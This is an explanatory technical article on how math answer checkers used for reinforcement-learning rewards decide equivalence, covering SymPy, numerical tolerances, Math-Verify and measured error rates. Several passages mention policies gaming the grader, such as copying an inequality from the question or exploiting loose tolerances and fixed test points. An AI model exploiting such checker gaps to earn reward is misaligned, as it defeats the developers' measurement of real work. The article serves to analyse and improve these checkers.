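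When SymPy checks whether an expression is positive, it returns True, False or None, where None means unknown. The documentation gives several reasons for None, including that the question is undecidable in general, but it also shows that even a simple expression can produce None. For real x, SymPy returns True for (x − 2)² + 1 but None for the expanded form, x² − 4x + 5. Tarski's procedure would settle this at once. SymPy doesn't attempt it because its internal calculations run such checks constantly and need quick results.

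### Decimals and time limits

If the algebra doesn't give 0, the inclusionAI grader tries to convert both expressions to decimals and accepts them if they differ by no more than about 0.01%. This lets it accept correct answers that `simplify` missed, but also wrong answers that the algebra had correctly rejected. For example, it accepts 99/70 for √2, although exact arithmetic easily shows that they differ. This step would fail for sec²y and tan²y + 1 because neither expression has a decimal value until y has one.

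The grader can run the parsing, algebra and decimal comparison in a separate process and stop it if it is still running after one second. A time limit is necessary because multiplying out a long product of brackets may not finish in a reasonable time. *Entropy Regularization* uses a similar sequence of comparisons and sets a five-second limit because model output "can induce pathological simplification".

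The grader returns False if a check takes longer than one second. The limit covers the whole process, so if simplify uses all of that time, the decimal comparison never starts, even if it would have accepted the answer immediately. The verdict also depends on how busy the machine is. A check that takes 0.8 seconds on an idle computer may take more than a second when hundreds of others are running at the same time, so the same answer can get a different reward.

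The time limit also has gaps. When the grader compares coordinates, matrices or equations, it calls the same algebraic functions directly instead of in the separate process, so a slow expression inside a pair of coordinates can hold up the grader unless the surrounding program has its own time limit. And if the separate process crashes before it returns a result, the grader waits indefinitely.

Other failures have the same result as a timeout. The code ignores errors in each algebraic comparison and continues, then returns False if no comparison succeeds. So False can mean that the answers differ, that the simplify function missed an identity, that the parser couldn't read the answer, or that a library was missing. SymPy's equals method returns None when it can't decide, but the grader treats None as False.

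NVIDIA's guide recommends recording parser failures separately from answers that the checker parsed but found not equivalent. The reward would be 0 in both cases, but the developer could see which kind of failure was common and fix it.

### How the errors add up

The grader accepts an answer if the first comparison succeeds, or the second, or any later one. The word "or" determines how their errors combine. Let E be the set of equivalent pairs of answers, and let Aᵢ be the set of pairs that comparison i accepts. Then

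$$\text{false positives} = \bigcup_i (A_i \setminus E), \qquad \text{false negatives} = \bigcap_i (E \setminus A_i)$$

The checker accepts an answer if at least one comparison in its sequence accepts it. The sequence is therefore sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong answer, only if every comparison in it is sound. A single complete comparison, one that accepts every right answer, would be enough to make the whole sequence complete.

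For example, SymPy could easily calculate that 1/12 and 11/2 differ by 65/12. But the grader never runs that calculation because the comparison without brackets has already accepted the answer, so improving the algebra wouldn't help.

The formula assumes that every comparison runs. However, the checker skips the symbolic comparison when two plain numbers don't match, and a timeout stops any remaining comparisons. Both can add false negatives, but neither can undo an earlier acceptance.

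Developers often notice a checker's false negatives first, since a right answer marked wrong is easy to spot in a log. The natural fix is to add another comparison or clean-up rule. *Entropy Regularization*, for example, cleans up each answer under two independent conventions and accepts a match under either. An addition like this can only lower the number of false negatives, and it can never remove a false positive. To remove one, the developer has to tighten or delete an existing comparison.

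The algebraic check can also miss equivalent answers. The grader compares two equations by moving all the terms of each to one side and checking whether the resulting expressions are equal or differ only in sign. It therefore accepts −34x − 45y + 20z − 100 = 0 for 34x + 45y − 20z + 100 = 0, another pair from its test list. But it rejects 4x² + y² = 4 for x² + y²/4 = 1, although both describe the same ellipse, because one expression is four times the other. A complete method exists for this problem too, but the grader doesn't use it.

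### Math-Verify

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, wrote the *Math-Verify* library to replace graders of this kind. Like them, it extracts an answer, converts it to a SymPy expression and compares it with the reference, but it can represent more types of answer. It treats {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} as equal to {1, 2, 3, 4}, and a < 2 as equivalent to 2 > a. It converts intervals to SymPy intervals, which record whether each endpoint is included.

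The library looks for answers in several formats, in order of priority, and by default returns the first one it can convert to a SymPy expression. This helps it handle unusual layouts, but if it can't parse the final answer, it may compare a different expression from the output.

Unlike a pure equality test, Math-Verify can give a different result when its two arguments are swapped. It accepts the interval (1, 2) as a policy's answer when the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. Hugging Face chose this rule to prevent reward hacking. Without it, a policy could earn the reward by copying the inequality from the question, as with an unevaluated integral.

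However, the rule treats a solved inequality the same as a copied one. If the reference is (1, 2), a policy that correctly solves |2x − 3| < 1 and writes 1 < x < 2 gets no reward. The developer accepts some false negatives to prevent policies from earning reward by copying the inequality. A setting allows the comparison in both directions for users who would rather accept some copied inequalities than reject correct answers.

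Chains of equations follow a similar rule. If the reference is 101, the library accepts the answer a + 2z = 2z + a = 101 because the chain ends in the right number, but if the reference is the whole chain, it rejects the answer 101. Hugging Face explains that it is hard to distinguish an equation from a calculation leading to a number, so the library uses the form of the reference as a guide.

Hugging Face also recommends stricter settings for training than for benchmarks. The library can repair malformed LaTeX, for example by reading `frac13` as 1/3. This is useful for measuring how much mathematics a model knows. In training, it would reward the model for writing bad LaTeX, so the recommended training settings turn it off.

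The installed version of Math-Verify can also affect the verdict. The piwheels page *math-verify* lists 17 releases between January 2025 and January 2026. PyTorch's library for reinforcement learning uses Math-Verify if it is installed and otherwise compares the two answers as strings, so sec²y gets no credit when the reference is tan²y + 1.

### Growing sets of equivalent forms

Meta's FAIR CodeGen team trained Code World Model, a language model for programming, on mathematics problems as well. Its report, *CWM* (2025), describes a checker that compares sets of rewritten answers instead of subtracting one answer from the other. One set starts with only the policy's answer and the other with only the reference. The checker adds rewritten forms to both sets, using text clean-up, decimal values and SymPy's simplifications, and accepts the answer if the sets share a form.

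In the running example, one set starts with sec²y and the other with tan²y + 1. If the rules rewrite both as 1/cos²y, both sets contain that expression and the checker accepts the answer, even if neither starting expression was rewritten as the other.

Keeping many forms of each answer avoids one weakness of simplify, because the checker can keep a longer form that might be useful later. But the two sets of forms may never share a member, even if the answers are equivalent. Subtracting one answer from the other has an advantage here because it gives the rules a fixed target, zero. A normal form is enough for that, whereas rewriting the answers separately requires something closer to a canonical form.

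The checker is sound as long as every rule preserves the value of the expression. Rounding to a decimal can change the value, so if two different numbers round to the same decimal, that decimal appears in both sets and the checker wrongly treats the numbers as equal.

*CWM* attributes its use of heuristics to the lack of a general normal form for mathematical expressions. The broad classes of expressions in Richardson's theorem do lack one. But the team restricted its problems to those with definite, easily verified answers, and many such answers, including fractions and polynomials, have normal forms.

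The team combined its checker with Math-Verify and counted an answer as correct if either accepted it. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one −1, provided that the output met the format rules, such as containing exactly one box. This method rewards right answers that only one checker accepts, but it also rewards wrong answers that either checker accepts. Requiring both to accept would have rewarded fewer wrong answers but penalised more right ones.

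## Testing equality by numerical evaluation

The last step of the grader described above converts both answers to decimals and compares them. A program can test expressions with variables in a similar way by substituting numbers for the variables. If sin 2x and 2 sin x cos x have the same value at several random values of x, they are probably the same function, and the program doesn't need any trigonometric identities to check this. The reliability of the test depends on the class of functions, the choice of points and the number of digits.

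### Random points and polynomials

For polynomials, there is a simple upper limit on the chance of error. Let p be a nonzero polynomial of total degree d, with any number of variables, and let S be a finite set of |S| numbers. If the program picks the value of each variable independently and at random from S, then

$$P(p = 0) \le \frac{d}{|S|}$$

Jacob Schwartz and Richard Zippel published versions of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma around 1980. To compare two polynomials, a program applies the lemma to their difference.

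With one variable, the bound holds because p has at most d roots. With two variables, let xᵏ be the highest power of x in p, and let c(y) be the polynomial that multiplies it. Since c has degree at most d − k, a random y is a root of c with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If y is not a root, p becomes a polynomial of degree k in x alone, and a random x is a root with probability at most k/|S|. These two bounds add up to d/|S|. Repeating the argument for each additional variable proves the bound for any number of variables.

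The product (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)⋯(x₃₀ + y₃₀) is impractical to multiply out, but evaluating it takes only 30 additions and 29 multiplications. If a policy gives a different polynomial of degree 30, and the checker picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 at random for each variable, it fails to detect the difference with probability at most 30/1,000,000. With three independent trials, the probability is at most 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

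In exact arithmetic, the test never rejects a right answer, because equal polynomials have equal values at every point. The bound also holds for every wrong answer, even one designed to pass, as long as the checker picks its points at random after receiving the answer. A checker that always uses x = 1, 2 and 3, for example, accepts x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) in place of x².

Exact values can have many digits, so a program can keep numbers short by working with remainders after division by a large prime. Richard Fateman described an early version of this in a mailing-list thread, Dhingra's *Mathematical equality of objects or expression in SymPy* (2016). Around 1968, W. A. Martin wrote a program that gave the variables random values and did all the arithmetic in a finite field, such as the remainders modulo a prime. If two expressions gave the same result, the program treated them as equal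 and replaced the longer one with the shorter.

### Functions with a power series

Sine and the exponential function have no degree, so the Schwartz–Zippel bound doesn't apply to them. But they are analytic, which means that near every point they equal a power series. All functions built from them and from polynomials by adding, multiplying and substituting one into another are also analytic.

Suppose f is analytic and not identically zero, but f(a) = 0. Near a, the series for f starts with a term c(x − a)ᵏ, where c is not 0. Very close to a, this term outweighs all the later ones, so f has no other zero there. The zeros of f are therefore isolated points, and a random real number between 0 and 1 has probability 0 of being one. With several variables, the zeros can form curves or surfaces. For example, sin(x − y) is zero along the line x = y, but a line has no area, so a random point in the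 plane almost surely misses it. In both cases, the set of zeros has measure zero.

In exact arithmetic, evaluating two different analytic functions at a single random real point would almost surely show that they differ. A computer cannot do this arithmetic, because a random real number has infinitely many digits. It can only compute more and more digits of the difference, and no finite number of zeros proves that the difference is 0.

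### Differences on a short interval

The absolute value is not analytic at 0, and functions that contain it can agree almost everywhere without being equivalent. Consider

$$f(x) = |x - 3| + |x - 3.001|, \qquad g(x) = |2x - 6.001|$$

The two agree whenever x − 3 and x − 3.001 have the same sign. They differ only between 3 and 3.001, by at most 0.001.

In *Equivalence test*, Chervenski (2015) proposed a purely numerical test to SymPy's developers. It compares two expressions at 15 random points, and Chervenski assumes that the probability of error becomes negligible with many points. The points come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If two expressions differ only between 3 and 3.001, each point has a chance of about 4.4 in a million of landing in that interval, and the chance that at least one of the 15 does is about 1 in 15,000. Finding the difference half the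 time would take about 156,000 points.

The expressions |F_a| − F_a from Richardson's theorem are an extreme case, since they may differ from zero only at enormous values of x.

The range of the random points also matters. If a checker draws only positive numbers, √(x²) and x agree at every point, so the checker accepts x in place of √(x²) even when the problem covers all real numbers.

### Too few digits

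Most programs calculate in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. Rounding can make equivalent expressions look different. Chervenski's function, for example, treats two expressions as different if their values differ by more than 10⁻¹⁵, but neighbouring double-precision numbers near 100 are about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ apart. If (x + 10)² and x² + 20x + 100 round to neighbouring numbers near 100, the function wrongly reports them as different.

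To avoid this, programs allow a small tolerance, but then they can miss real differences. Johansson's example, e^(π√163), equals 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which agrees with a whole number to 30 digits. Van der Hoeven (2001), in *Zero-testing, witness conjectures and differential diophantine approximation*, uses a smaller relative of it:

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}/3} - 640320 \approx 6 \times 10^{-10}$$

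In double precision, rounding the exponent can shift the result by more than 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, nearly as much as the difference itself. Van der Hoeven notes that engineers test constants in double precision because it is very fast and usually works. He adds that no higher fixed precision solves the problem.

Integrals that David Borwein and his son Jonathan studied agree with simple constants to many more digits. The integral

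$$\int_0^\infty \frac{\sin x}{x}\cdot\frac{\sin(x/3)}{x/3}\cdots\frac{\sin(x/13)}{x/13}\,dx$$

is exactly π/2, and so are the shorter versions that stop at x/3, x/5 and so on. Adding one more factor, with x/15, makes the integral smaller than π/2 by about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹.

We can see why by expressing the integral in terms of repeated averages. The starting graph is a box with height 1 between −1 and 1 and height 0 elsewhere. For the factor with x/3, we replace the height at each point with the average height over the interval that reaches 1/3 to either side. We then repeat this with 1/5, 1/7 and so on. The integral equals π/2 times the final height at the centre. Each round of averaging brings heights below 1 closer to the centre, but the centre itself stays at 1 until the sum 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + ⋯ exceeds 1. The sum is about 0.955 up to 1/13, and adding 1/15 brings it to about 1.022.

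Multiplying the integrand by 2 cos x makes the box twice as wide, so the sum has to exceed 2, which first happens at 1/113. With the factor for 1/113 included, the integral differs from π/2 by about 2.3 × 10⁻¹³⁸, so a program that computed 100 digits would find that they all agree. Van der Hoeven calls such cases "high precision fraud", a phrase from the title of a 1992 article by Jonathan and Peter Borwein.

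### SymPy's equals method

SymPy's tutorial describes the equals method as a test at random points, but it does more than that. The SymPy source code shows these steps, slightly simplified here:

1. Return True if the two expressions have the same structure.
2. Simplify the difference, and return True if the result is 0.
3. Evaluate what is left with every variable set to 0, then to 1, then to a random real number between −1 and 1, and finally to a random complex number. Return False if two of the values differ, since zero cannot vary.
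4. If the difference is a constant, calculate it, and return False if it is clearly not 0.
5. If the difference is a number that seems to be 0, try to prove it algebraically, for instance by computing its minimal polynomial. If that polynomial is x, the number is 0 and the method returns True.
6. Otherwise, return None.

Suppose the two answers are √(3 + 2√2) and 1 + √2, and that step 2 fails to simplify their difference. Evaluating the difference numerically gives something like 0.000…, which doesn't prove whether the answers are equal, so the method continues to step 5, which uses the minimal polynomial to decide. SymPy also tracks how many digits of each value are reliable. According to the SymPy reference manual, the test is inconclusive when the values agree or have no reliable digits.

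In SymPy's source code, equals never returns True only because two expressions agree at random points, though it does return False when they disagree. Chris Smith, a SymPy developer, explained this design in the thread Chervenski started. The method uses random values to show that a constant is not zero, and if they fail to show this, it has to try to prove that the constant is zero. A year later, in the thread Dhingra started, Aaron Meurer, one of SymPy's lead developers, wrote that a True from equals could be wrong because random numerical tests don't prove equality. When Smith asked for an example, Meurer replied, "Maybe I misremembered how it works". A wrong True is still possible, but it would come from a bug or an invalid simplification.

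Graders derived from Qwen2.5-Math lose most of this caution, because their later decimal comparison can overrule even a correct False from equals.

### Mathematica's PossibleZeroQ

Mathematica has a separate zero-testing function that never returns "unknown". Wolfram's *PossibleZeroQ* documentation says the function returns True if basic symbolic and numerical methods suggest that an expression is zero, and False otherwise. It calls the function "a quick but not always accurate test" and gives the undecidability of the general problem as the reason.

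One of its examples uses the error function, erf, which comes from probability theory:

$$\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\ln 4 + 2\ln\sin\tfrac{\pi}{8}\right) - \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\ln(2-\sqrt2)\right)$$

This expression is 0, because 4 sin²(π/8) = 2 − √2. The conservative test, Equal, cannot determine this and returns the comparison unchanged. PossibleZeroQ evaluates the expression numerically and accepts it as zero. FullSimplify is slower, but it proves that the expression is zero.

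Wolfram also documents cases where PossibleZeroQ is wrong. In one, the user subtracts one exact form of √2 + √3 from another and adds 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The result is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, but PossibleZeroQ returns True. In another, Mathematica finds an algebraic number that matches π to thousands of digits. The difference between that number and π cannot be 0 because π is transcendental, but PossibleZeroQ again returns True.

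Equality is decidable for explicit algebraic numbers, so users can switch to an exact method whose answers are provably correct. The errors in the first example therefore come from choosing speed over certainty.

### How much a tolerance accepts

The Qwen-derived grader accepts two numbers a and b if

$$|a - b| \le 10^{-4} \cdot \max(|a|, |b|)$$

If the reference is π and the parser reads it as the number rather than the Greek letter, the grader treats some common approximations as follows.

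| Answer | Relative difference from π | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| 355/113 | 0.000000085 | Yes |
| 3.1416 | 0.0000023 | Yes |
| 3.142 | 0.00013 | No |
| 22/7 | 0.00040 | No |
| 3.14 | 0.00051 | No |

None of these equals π. If the problem asks for an exact value, the grader should reject all five. If it allows rounding to two decimal places, 3.14 is the expected answer, but the grader rejects it. No single tolerance suits both kinds of problem.

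A relative tolerance also covers more whole numbers as the numbers grow. An integer that is off by one passes once the values reach about 10,000. If the reference is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, every whole number within 104 of it passes, including 208 wrong ones. The grader applies the same tolerance in its rule about factors of 100, so it also accepts every whole number within about 10,485 of 104,857,600. In total, it accepts more than 21,000 wrong whole numbers for this reference.

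When the reference is 0, the relative tolerance rejects every nonzero answer, even a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁷, because the right-hand side of the formula is only a ten-thousandth of the answer's own size. An absolute tolerance, such as "within 10⁻⁶", is too lenient for very small values. It would treat Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ in SI units, as equal to 0.

For matrices, the grader's symbolic step rounds each entry to three decimal places and compares the results. An entry of 0.0004 rounds to 0, so it matches an entry of 0. Rounding can also match two numbers but fail to match two that are closer together. The numbers 0.33251 and 0.33349 match because both round to 0.333, although they differ by almost 0.001. But 0.33349 and 0.33351, which differ by only 0.00002, round to 0.333 and 0.334 and do not match.

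One adaptation of the code adds a rule that rounds every number below 1 to two significant digits before comparing. The rule is probably meant for small decimals such as 5.56 × 10⁻¹⁰, the example in its comments, but it also applies to every negative number. If the reference is −120, the answer −123 passes, because both become −1.2 × 10².

Computer algebra systems use much smaller tolerances. According to Wolfram, Mathematica's Equal ignores at most the last seven binary digits of a double-precision number, a relative difference of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is more than a billion times smaller than the grader's tolerance. It is meant to allow for calculation rounding errors, while the grader's tolerance also has to allow for rounding in answers written as decimals. A checker could apply the larger tolerance only when one of the answers contains a decimal point.

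### Comparing symbolic and numerical tests

*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt et al., 2026) compares the two approaches on formulas from physics. The benchmark tests programs that try to recover a known formula from data, so it has to check whether a proposed formula is equivalent to the original. It counts two formulas as a match if they differ only by an added constant or a constant factor, which would be too lenient for marking answers.

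The symbolic test uses SymPy to simplify the difference and the ratio of the two formulas and checks whether either is constant. The numerical test evaluates both formulas at 1,000 random points, with each variable between −100 and 100, and checks whether the differences or the ratios are nearly constant.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues made two versions of each formula in a collection taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. They made an equivalent version with SymPy functions such as expand and factor, and a non-equivalent version by replacing the variable x₀ with x₀ + 1. The symbolic and numerical tests both classified every pair correctly. The symbolic test took 2.55 seconds on average and the numerical test 0.03 seconds, so the benchmark uses only the numerical test.

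This is good evidence about speed, but the pairs were easy for both tests. SymPy had produced the equivalent versions, so its simplifier only had to undo its own steps. A model may reach the same answer by a different method and write it in a form that SymPy's functions would never produce. The non-equivalent versions differed from the originals by a large amount at most points. None was a near miss, such as 355/113 for π or an expression that differs from the original only on a short interval.

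Kahlmeyer and colleagues state that the numerical test cannot reject equivalent formulas, but this is true only without rounding errors. At x = 100, (x + 1)eˣ and xeˣ + eˣ are both about 2.7 × 10⁴⁵, and their double-precision values can differ by more than 10²⁹. Rounding makes the differences vary enormously, and only the ratio, which stays very close to 1, shows that the formulas match.

The paper's introduction uses x² and x² + log x to show that the choice of points matters. At x = 2, the values are 4 and about 4.69. At x = 300, they differ by only 0.006%, which is within the Qwen-derived grader's tolerance. A numerical test with a relative tolerance therefore needs some points where the smaller terms change the value by more than that tolerance.

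How serious an error is depends on what the test is for. When Kahlmeyer and colleagues generated new formulas for their benchmark, they discarded any whose values at 100 fixed points matched those of an earlier one. If two different formulas matched, they lost one usable formula out of thousands, but when the test grades a model's answers during training, the same error rewards a wrong answer.

### How many digits would be enough

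If numbers with exponentials and logarithms had zero bounds like those for algebraic numbers, a zero test would only need to compute as many digits as the bound requires and check whether any were nonzero. Richardson's test for numbers, which has no known limit on its running time, would then have a known limit.

Van der Hoeven calls proposals for such bounds witness conjectures. They concern numbers built from integers using arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. The size n of an expression counts its operations and the digits of its integers. A witness conjecture states that, for a specified function ϖ, every nonzero number with an expression of size n has a nonzero digit within its first ϖ(n) decimal places.

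Without a further condition, even short expressions can come absurdly close to 0. For any large t,

$$e^{\,t + e^{-t}} - e^{t} - 1 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-t}$$

When t = e^(e^10), the number of zeros between the decimal point and the value's first nonzero digit is itself 9,566 digits long. The conjectures therefore allow exponentials only of numbers between −1 and 1. Exponentials of larger numbers have to be written as products, so e¹⁰⁰ becomes a hundred factors of e, which makes the expression correspondingly longer.

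With this restriction, the strongest version is that ϖ(n) is a constant multiple of n, so an expression twice as long needs at most twice as many digits. Richardson called his version the uniformity conjecture. The linear version is false. *The Uniformity Conjecture* (Richardson, 2000) gives a technique for generating counterexamples and proposes a revised version that avoids the known ones. MathWorld's *Uniformity Conjecture* entry still reports that Richardson searched systematically for counterexamples and found none.

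Van der Hoeven (2006), in *Counterexamples to Witness Conjectures*, constructs one from the function

$$\Phi(z) = 2\ln\!\left(1 - \ln\!\left(1 - \tfrac{z}{2}\right)\right) - z$$

In the power series of Φ, the terms in z and z² cancel and the first remaining term is z³/24, so Φ(z) is much smaller than z when z is small. If we apply Φ repeatedly, starting from z = 1/2, each application roughly doubles the size of the expression, because z occurs twice in the formula. Each application also roughly cubes the value and divides it by 24, so once the value is small, the number of zeros after the decimal point at least triples each time.

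| Applications of Φ | Size of the formula in z | Value at z = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.0057 |
| 2 | 31 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3 | 71 | 1.9 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 4 | 151 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
| 5 | 311 | 9 × 10⁻²³⁸ |

The number of digits needed grows roughly like n^1.58, where the exponent is ln 3/ln 2, so it eventually exceeds any constant multiple of n.

If the expressions may also contain algebraic numbers, no power of n is enough. Van der Hoeven shows that some functions contain z only twice but have a series that starts at an arbitrarily high power of z, such as z¹⁰⁰. Each application of that function still doubles the size of the expression but multiplies the number of zeros by about 100.

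A faster-growing bound may still hold. Van der Hoeven hopes to prove one that grows roughly like e^(n²), but it would be useless in practice because it would require more than 10¹⁷³ digits for n = 20. Until someone proves a much smaller bound, a long row of zeros is strong evidence of equality but not a proof.

For answers of ordinary length, though, a few hundred digits would be enough to tell many unequal values apart. They would separate e^(π√163) from the nearest whole number, the integrals above from π/2, and every value in the last table from 0. Computing that many digits takes a fraction of a second for most closed forms. The Qwen-derived grader instead compares about four digits.

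## Measured errors of checkers in use

A checker's code shows which answers it could get wrong, but not how often they occur. To count errors, researchers need pairs of answers whose correct verdict they already know. Richardson's theorem can explain an error only if the answers come from a class of expressions in which equality is undecidable, so we can check this for each count.

### Rewriting the reference answers

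Hugging Face had reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and blamed LaTeX parsing. In September 2026, Xin published an audit that breaks such failures down by type without using human judges. Xin took a reference answer and rewrote it in a way that cannot change its meaning, for instance by adding a space or turning 1/3 into 12/36. A checker that rejects the result has made a mistake. Changing the meaning, for instance by adding 1 to a whole number, gives answers that every checker should reject.

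The audit used 4,990 reference answers. Xin took 2,990 of them from public collections of problems and created the other 2,000, because sets and intervals account for only 0.1% of the answers in those collections. With 43 kinds of rewriting and four checkers, the audit produced 307,420 verdicts.

Two of the checkers use Math-Verify, one with the default setting, which looks for LaTeX, and the other with a setting that looks only for plain expressions such as 3/4. A third uses code descended from DeepSeekMath to clean up both strings and compare them. The last is a cascade much like the Qwen-derived grader, comparing the strings, then the decimal values with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, then the SymPy expressions.

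Xin counted a rejection as an error only if the checker is claimed to handle that kind of rewriting, so the percentages in the middle column below cover different sets of pairs for different checkers. The last column, calculated from Xin's counts, uses the same 31,266 equivalent pairs for all four, and a perfect checker would score 100%.

| Checker | Accepted, of the pairs it claims to handle | Accepted, of all 31,266 pairs |
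|---|---|---|
| String clean-up | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |

The string comparison rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. It leads in the middle column because that column leaves out these pairs, which are outside its stated scope. The order of the top two also depends on the mix of answers. Without the made-up answers, the cascade accepts 88.3% and the string comparison 87.8%, although Xin describes the order as unchanged.

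### Spaces, full stops and crashes

In its default setting, Math-Verify rejected about 6,285 correct answers. Of these, 5,846 (93.0%) differed from the reference only in whitespace or punctuation. For example, the library accepts a LaTeX fraction for 1/2 but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. Almost all the others were sets (238) or used different LaTeX commands for brackets (about 200). Math-Verify accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions.

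The 93% figure partly reflects the choice of tests, since half of all the pairs test whitespace and punctuation. The rejection rate for each type doesn't depend on how many pairs of that type were included. Math-Verify rejected sets about as often (37.5%) as answers with changed whitespace or punctuation (37.2%), and rejected answers with changed brackets less often (18.7%). Xin also notes that models don't produce all these variants equally often. For example, a full stop after an answer usually falls outside the box. The audit therefore doesn't show how many points a model loses.

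The SymPy cascade failed in a different way. It judged 27,299 of the equivalent pairs, all correctly, and crashed on the other 3,967 because its parser could not read the input. The crashes included all 2,062 unreduced fractions, which cross-multiplying would have shown to be equivalent if the program had reached the comparison.

Xin counted crashes separately from rejections. This matters most for wrong answers, because a checker that crashed on every one would otherwise appear to have no false positives. Developers can also see from the separate counts what to repair. The cascade needs a better parser, while Math-Verify needs to remove full stops and line breaks before comparing answers.

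### When a tolerance accepts the next whole number

To test for wrong acceptances, Xin changed whole-number answers by 1. Suppose the reference is a positive whole number N and the answer is N + 1. With a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, measured against the reference, the cascade accepts the answer if

$$|(N+1) - N| \le 10^{-4} N, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad N \ge 10{,}000$$

The results match this exactly. The cascade rejected all 1,081 of these wrong answers when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when the reference was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected every one.

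The cascade accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers, averaged over all the references. This average depends mostly on how many large numbers the test contained. The rate would be 0% on AIME problems, whose answers never exceed 999, and 100% on problems with answers above 10,000. These errors come entirely from applying a tolerance to whole numbers, which are easy to compare exactly.

### Right answers that a model wrote

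*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined answers written by a model, whereas Xin's variants are artificial. A model with 7 billion parameters answered each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and Xu and colleagues graded the answers with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in reinforcement learning. It rejected about 226,000 boxed answers. Two other language models then rechecked the rejected answers, and Xu and colleagues counted an answer as right only if both models accepted it. By this count, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were right.

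The count seems reliable. The researchers checked 200 of these answers by hand and found one wrong. The total may also miss some right answers, because both models had to agree.

The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all the right answers. The model wrote about a million answers. If every answer outside the rejected group was right and accepted, the checker rejected about one right answer in ten. The true share is somewhat higher, since some of the other answers had no box or were wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar figure from another study, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones.

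The most common cause of error in *TinyV* was ordinary language in one of the two answers, such as when the reference is "any odd number of participants" and the model writes "odd". Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as k < −5 for the interval (−∞, −5). A language model sorted the errors into these groups, so the ranking is less certain than the total.

Some of the examples would not count as errors under the definition of equivalence used here. One pairs the reference 600/7 with the answer 85.71, and another pairs 1.27% with 1.3%. Whether a rounded answer should be rewarded depends on the question, but a checker that marks these numbers as unequal is correct.

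The group closest to Richardson's theorem contains logarithms and trigonometric functions. The example given for it is

$$\frac{\log 2}{\log 2 - \log 3} \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 3 - \ln 2}$$

Changing the base of the logarithms multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number. A checker then only needs to treat the two logarithms as variables a and b and compare a/(a − b) with −a/(b − a), which are equal rational functions.

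### One set of outputs, three scores

Different checkers can give very different scores to the same outputs. *DAPO*'s checker looks for a final line that begins with "Answer:" and compares strings. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) scored outputs from two Qwen3 models with three checkers: this one, a version of it that can also read boxed answers, and Math-Verify. Each model had answered every problem eight times.

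| Model and problems | "Answer:" line, strings | Boxed answers too, strings | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |

The first step, reading boxed answers too, adds 59.6 points for the smaller model on MATH-500. This is an extreme case, because the prompt asked for an "Answer:" line but the models had learned in earlier training to put their answers in a box. Gupta and Joshi report that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes, by up to 10 points.

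Switching to Math-Verify adds another 18.2 points for the smaller model and 22.8 for the larger one. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* attributes this gain to SymPy's ability to recognise equivalent expressions. But Math-Verify also extracts answers differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate SymPy's contribution. On AIME, where all answers are integers and algebra should hardly matter, the switch still adds 1 to 3.5 points.

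Most of the gap on MATH-500 probably comes from equivalent forms, since it is much larger than the gap on AIME. The examples are 0.5 for 1/2, 2√2 for √8, x² − 2x + 1 for (x − 1)², ½(p − q) for (p − q)/2, and 1/2 in brackets for 1/2. A program can decide equality for all of these with the methods for fractions, roots and polynomials, so the gap measures the error that comes from doing no algebra.

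### Disagreements judged by people

Math-Verify can also be wrong when it accepts an answer. The evidence comes from Principia VerifyBench, a set of answer pairs in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, March 2026). The answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions, many much longer than a typical competition answer.

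The researchers graded two models' answers with both Math-Verify and OpenAI's language model o3. They then sampled 100 answers that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Two people judged each answer and could abstain when unsure. The researchers kept the 168 answers on which both gave the same verdict. We can calculate the following counts from the paper's precision and recall.

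| | People: equivalent | People: not equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify accepted | 5 | 88 |
| Math-Verify rejected | 70 | 5 |

Math-Verify was right about 10 of the 168 pairs, or 5.95%. The sample contains only pairs on which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed, so this figure does not measure Math-Verify's accuracy on ordinary answers, where the two may agree on the great majority of pairs. Exactly one of them must be right about each pair in the sample, so o3's 94.05% is the remainder.

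The sample also doesn't show whether wrong acceptances are more common than wrong rejections, because the researchers drew 100 disagreements of each kind. To estimate the rate of wrong acceptances, we would need to know how often Math-Verify accepts an answer that o3 rejects. If this happens for 1 answer in 100, the sample suggests about 0.95 wrong acceptances per 100 answers, and if it happens for 1 in 10, about 9.5. Any wrong answers that both accept would add to these figures.

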